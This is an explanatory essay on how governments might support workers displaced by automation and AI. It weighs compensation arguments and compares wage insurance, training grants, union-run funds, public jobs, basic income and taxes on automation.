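Suppose automation adds $100 to some people's incomes and takes $40 from others, and each dollar of compensation costs another 30 cents in administration and discouraged work. Full compensation costs $52, which leaves the winners with $48. Lehr and Restrepo's model of routine jobs suggests that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, since workers in disrupted jobs lose 1 to 3 percent of their lifetime welfare while others gain 8 percent.

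People who gain from economic change have seldom compensated those who lose their jobs to it. In 1954 the president of the American steelworkers' union, David McDonald, asked a federal commission to endorse help for workers displaced by trade, but the commission rejected the idea 16 to 1. President Kennedy later argued that people injured by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact", and Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962. By the 1970s, union members were calling it "burial insurance". Most displaced workers lack the bargaining power of the West Coast dockworkers, so a promise of compensation is worth more to them if it becomes law before the change happens.

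Critics can reply that everyone gains from automation over a lifetime. A displaced clerk has always worn cheap clothes because power looms replaced hand weavers, and has never paid the weavers' descendants anything. But the clerk's neighbours got the same benefit and kept their jobs, so the present loss falls on only a few of the people who gained. Equitable Growth therefore argues for adjustment programmes only when losses are significant, concentrated and persistent. The average Swedish worker in a declining occupation might not meet that standard, but the lowest earners in those occupations have a better claim.

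### Training in good faith

Many displaced workers trained for jobs that schools, employers and governments encouraged them to take. They could not easily have known better, since even the US government's forecasts missed much of the occupational decline that Edin and colleagues studied.

The state does not refund the investment of a restaurant owner whose business fails, although the owner also acted in good faith. A displaced translator differs from an investor because ten years of training cannot be spread across many occupations the way savings can be spread across many companies. Translators' pay also probably did not include a premium for the risk, because employers need to offer one only if workers foresee it.

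This argument weakens as warnings about AI become familiar, so it is stronger for someone who became a translator in 2005 than for someone who starts training in 2026. It also doesn't apply to young people whom employers never hired. A program that guaranteed former salaries would pay the most to those who had earned the most. The argument supports protecting people from a severe fall in income more than it supports restoring their old position.

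### Incentives, waste and delay

Think-tank fellow Solon and former US senator Gramm argued in 2026 that earlier efforts to ease such transitions did little for the workers involved and raised costs for society. They warn that new programmes could leave millions of workers idle.

Benefits can encourage people to wait for a job like their old one, which is a serious mistake if the occupation is disappearing. This effect was modest in the United States during the Great Recession. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, also judges such effects generally limited and notes that they matter less when jobs are scarce across the economy. The incentive problem is worse when benefits fall as earnings rise, as they did for injured Danish workers who retrained.

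Training subsidies can also go to people who would have trained anyway:

**cost per additional trainee = grant ÷ share who enrol only because of it**

If 100 people each receive a $5,000 training grant and 60 of them would have enrolled without it, each additional trainee costs $12,500. The share who would have enrolled anyway can be much higher. When longer unemployment benefits raised college enrolment in Ohio by about 10 percent, roughly ten of every eleven students would have enrolled without the extension. The money still helped those ten pay their bills, but a government should not count their later earnings as a result of its policy. It could aim grants at people who rarely enrol, such as older workers, although they have fewer years to benefit.

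Public support can slow useful change, depending on what it pays for. Under Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, struggling employers cut hours instead of staff, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* credits the scheme with helping Germany become the only G7 country to avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 crisis. The scheme works well when customers are likely to return, but in a permanently shrinking occupation it would pay people to stay in jobs that will not last.

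Help with moving can have the opposite effect, as the Swedish unions' acceptance of new technology suggests. Raimondo predicts that if AI creates a few trillionaires and very high unemployment, people will riot and demand rules to stop it (Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*). If she is right, refusing support could delay automation more than providing it.

Solon and Gramm's complaint about results is harder to answer, because ordinary training has had small average effects in randomised trials, and a permanent programme can continue to produce them for decades. The complaint is weaker against wage insurance, which raised employment for a time and saved the government money.

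### Displaced by a machine or by a recession

Imagine two insurance clerks of the same age, each earning $40,000. One loses her job to software, and the other loses his when his employer goes bankrupt in a recession. Both end up in warehouse jobs paying $28,000. It is hard to see why the first should receive money that the second does not.

Defenders of special schemes can argue that automation, unlike a recession, produces gains that could fund compensation. But those gains do not make a clerk displaced by automation more deserving than one laid off in a recession. Defenders can also point to the Goldman Sachs study, in which workers displaced by technology lost more on average than other displaced workers. However, losses vary so much between individuals that the cause of a layoff is a poor guide to who needs help.

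Supporters of special help for workers displaced by trade also argued that the government was responsible because it had lowered the tariffs. This argument is weaker for automation, because companies can usually adopt software without an act of Congress. Governments do share some responsibility for automation, since they subsidise research and set the taxes on machines and wages. But they also share some for recessions, so this alone doesn't justify treating automation differently from other causes of job loss.

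Special schemes also have a practical weakness, because someone has to predict or prove the cause of job losses. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who suggested a decade ago that people should stop training as radiologists. Radiology is now more popular than ever, and a subsidy for displaced radiologists would have gone to the wrong people. The article recommends repairing ordinary unemployment insurance instead. Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* likewise proposes reducing the harm of job loss, whatever the cause. President Nixon took a similar approach in 1973, when he proposed phasing out TAA and offering more generous unemployment benefits to everyone.

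General schemes also have gaps. Equitable Growth reports that almost 75 percent of unemployed Americans who might have qualified for benefits in 2022 did not apply. Some were unsure of the rules, and others gave up on a complicated application. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favours targeted policies on the grounds that AI will affect some workers much more than others.

Support can be targeted by the size of a worker's loss, without establishing its cause. Wage insurance open to everyone would pay both clerks in the warehouse the same amount. If the clerk from the bankrupt firm found another insurance job at $40,000, he would receive nothing, and nobody would need to investigate why his employer failed. Wage insurance does not help people who find no work, whose need is better measured by how long they have been searching. It also leaves out people who never had a job to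 lose, though there is no obvious reason of fairness to rank them below the clerks.

### How the proposals work

**Wage and transition insurance.** *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, by the economist Robert Litan (October 2026), presents a costed plan to protect workers from disruption caused by AI. Litan had proposed general wage insurance ten years earlier. In an example from Brookings' *Wage insurance* (2016), a worker who earned $800 a week takes a job at $400. The insurance pays half of the loss, up to $200 a week, which raises the worker's income to $600.

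Under that earlier plan, payments begin only when workers have a new job and end two years after they lost the old one (Brookings, 2016). At $200 a week, someone who finds work after 13 weeks receives $18,200 over the remaining 91 weeks, and someone who takes a year receives $10,400. Each week of delay therefore costs the worker $200 in insurance as well as a week's pay. A clerk whose salary fell from $40,000 to $28,000 after a six-month search would receive about $115 a week, or $9,000 in total.

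A small addition to the federal unemployment insurance tax would finance the scheme. About 1.1 million long-tenured Americans lose their jobs in a year. Some 65 percent of them find work, and about half of those, or 360,000 people, earn less than before. Paying each of these people $9,000 would cost about $3.2 billion, or $19 for each person in the labour force. If five times as many workers were displaced, the cost would rise to about $95 per person. This rough calculation leaves out people who had held their jobs for less than three years, as well as the tax and benefit savings from an earlier return to work.

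In November 2026, Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argued that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers now. In March, the organisation had concluded from TAA that programmes should match the scale of the disruption, pay out without a long approval process, and let workers choose their own direction. It also recommended combining compensation with help to change jobs and collecting better data on where displacement is happening. These principles address the failures that kept TAA from reaching people. They do not solve the problem of weak courses, although Equitable Growth also wants better training models.

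Senator Mark Warner's U.S. Senate bill, the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, would set up a national board to support training and education as AI spreads. If it created training and education places before large layoffs, it would add to the capacity to help displaced workers adjust.

**Union-run insurance.** In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes letting workers choose between their state's unemployment insurance and a fund run by a union or a similar organisation that the government has certified. The fund would pay benefits, find vacancies and arrange retraining. Employers, workers and the federal government would contribute, and a fund could charge its members more for extra services.

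The plan is meant to increase the number of people who claim benefits and give workers more say over how employers introduce technology. If a fund for translators faced a surge in claims, the state would transfer enough money to cover the benefits. This protects the fund from the decline of its members' occupation but gives it less reason to control costs. In a poll commissioned by the organisation that published the proposal, at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments for and against it.

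**State pilots.** Raimondo founded the nonprofit RAISE US with Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana. Boak reports that it has more than $500 million and will begin in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. It plans to connect schools more closely with employers and to explore tax changes that encourage firms to keep people employed. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Raimondo expects Congress to do little in the next few years and wants states to test ideas that it could adopt later.

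At $13,000 a place, $500 million would train about 38,000 people, fewer than 1 percent of the 6.1 million Americans in occupations with high AI exposure and low capacity to adapt. So the pilots are more valuable as experiments than as a safety net. How much anyone learns from them will depend on whether they use lotteries or other fair comparisons. Some of the partners sell the technology that may displace workers, which is a good reason for independent evaluation.

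**Public jobs.** Edwards (2026), an American labour economist, suggests letting unemployed people choose public work instead of benefits, for instance in an expanded AmeriCorps, the federal service programme. She considers health insurance the main obstacle to long-term help. Americans who lose a job can often keep their employer's health plan, but they have to pay the employer's share as well as their own. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote in The American Prospect that a tax on AI should fund jobs in care, teaching and infrastructure, on the model of the New Deal's Works Progress Administration. Public jobs would address a shortage of vacancies, which training cannot do, but one million jobs at $28,000 would cost $28 billion a year in wages alone.

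**Basic income.** A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not they work. Paying $1,000 a month to about 265 million American adults would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year before any of it came back in tax. That is about a thousand times the estimate for wage insurance, yet it would replace less than a third of a displaced clerk's $40,000 salary. It would also reach people other schemes miss, including young people who have never had a job and carers who are not looking for one.

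Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, objects that Silicon Valley promoted basic income as a way to live with permanently higher joblessness instead of preventing it. Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants full employment to be the goal and has the same objection to newer plans for an "AI dividend". Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, sees no need for a new kind of programme. Most Americans are not in work at any given time, because they are children, pensioners, carers or unemployed, and welfare states already have ways to support such people. Productive machines would make that support easier to afford.

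### Taxes on automation

When an American employer replaces a clerk earning $40,000 with software, it saves $3,060 a year in payroll tax as well as the salary. Casar calls this, in effect, a tax break for automation. A tax on AI could both reduce this advantage and pay for support for displaced workers.

The two aims partly conflict, since a tax that prevents automation raises no money from it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, also point out that officials would have to define AI, that firms could pass the tax on to customers, and that computing could move to countries without the tax. South Korea partly avoided the definition problem by reducing an existing tax credit for investment in automation.

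Other proposals tax the owners' gains instead of each use of a machine. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public investment fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund that technology firms would contribute to. Such plans have a political advantage in the United States because the Senate can pass tax laws by a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes.

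The choice of tax matters most if human work loses its value across the economy. Payroll taxes would then bring in less money just as more people needed support. Taxes on profits, land or computing power would be a more reliable source of revenue.

### Matching support to the kind of decline

| Design | Who qualifies | What it fixes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Displaced workers in lower-paid new jobs | Missing insurance against lower pay | No new job to take |
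| Training places and grants | People who can complete a course | Lack of credit, too few places | No occupation to train for |
| Union-run insurance | Workers who choose the fund | Low take-up, little say over technology | Benefits run out before work returns |
| Public jobs | Unemployed people who opt in | Too few vacancies | Work of little value |
| Basic income | Everyone | Income no longer follows from work | Costly when most people have jobs |

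When an occupation shrinks slowly, retirement and normal turnover can account for much of the decline. The state then needs to help the minority whom employers dismiss, especially the lowest earners. Unemployment insurance, job-search help and wage insurance suit them well, while a large new training system would probably spend much of its money on people who would have changed jobs anyway. *Kurzarbeit* would be a mistake unless orders had fallen only temporarily.

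When an occupation declines quickly but there are jobs elsewhere, the systems that help workers move come under more pressure. Help needs to start before the layoffs take effect, as it often does in Sweden, and training places need to exist already. Good sector programmes are the best ones to expand, provided they train people for several growing occupations rather than crowding them into one. Workers also need enough income to finish a course. Wage insurance remains useful, but when there are few vacancies it may mainly change who gets them. A temporary tax on automation is easiest to justify in this case, because slowing job losses at their peak gives more people time to move.

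If demand for human labour falls permanently, retraining will not lead to jobs. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* describes skills as the most powerful defence against technological disruption, but that is true only while employers will pay for them. Wage insurance would also fail, because it requires a new job. So would ordinary unemployment benefits, as a reader of The Argument pointed out in a comment, because they last about half a year and require people to apply for jobs. Unemployment benefits with no time limit, no job applications and no need for a previous job would be a basic income. For those who share Sperling's view that work matters for more than its pay, shorter working hours or public jobs could still spread the available work.

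Governments cannot be sure in advance which kind of decline they face, so several proposals provide for more than one. Marinescu proposes extended benefits, retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI, and a move towards an income guarantee if joblessness becomes large and lasting. Anthropic bases its recommendations on AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year, and aims to buy time. For its milder scenario, it proposes training grants, wage insurance and looser occupational licensing, according to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*.

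A law could make such a change automatic, for example by extending benefits when job searches get longer. The unemployment rate alone would be a poor trigger because it doesn't count people who have given up looking. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs would still reflect them, and a separate measure for people aged 20 to 24 could show a fall in hiring even without layoffs.
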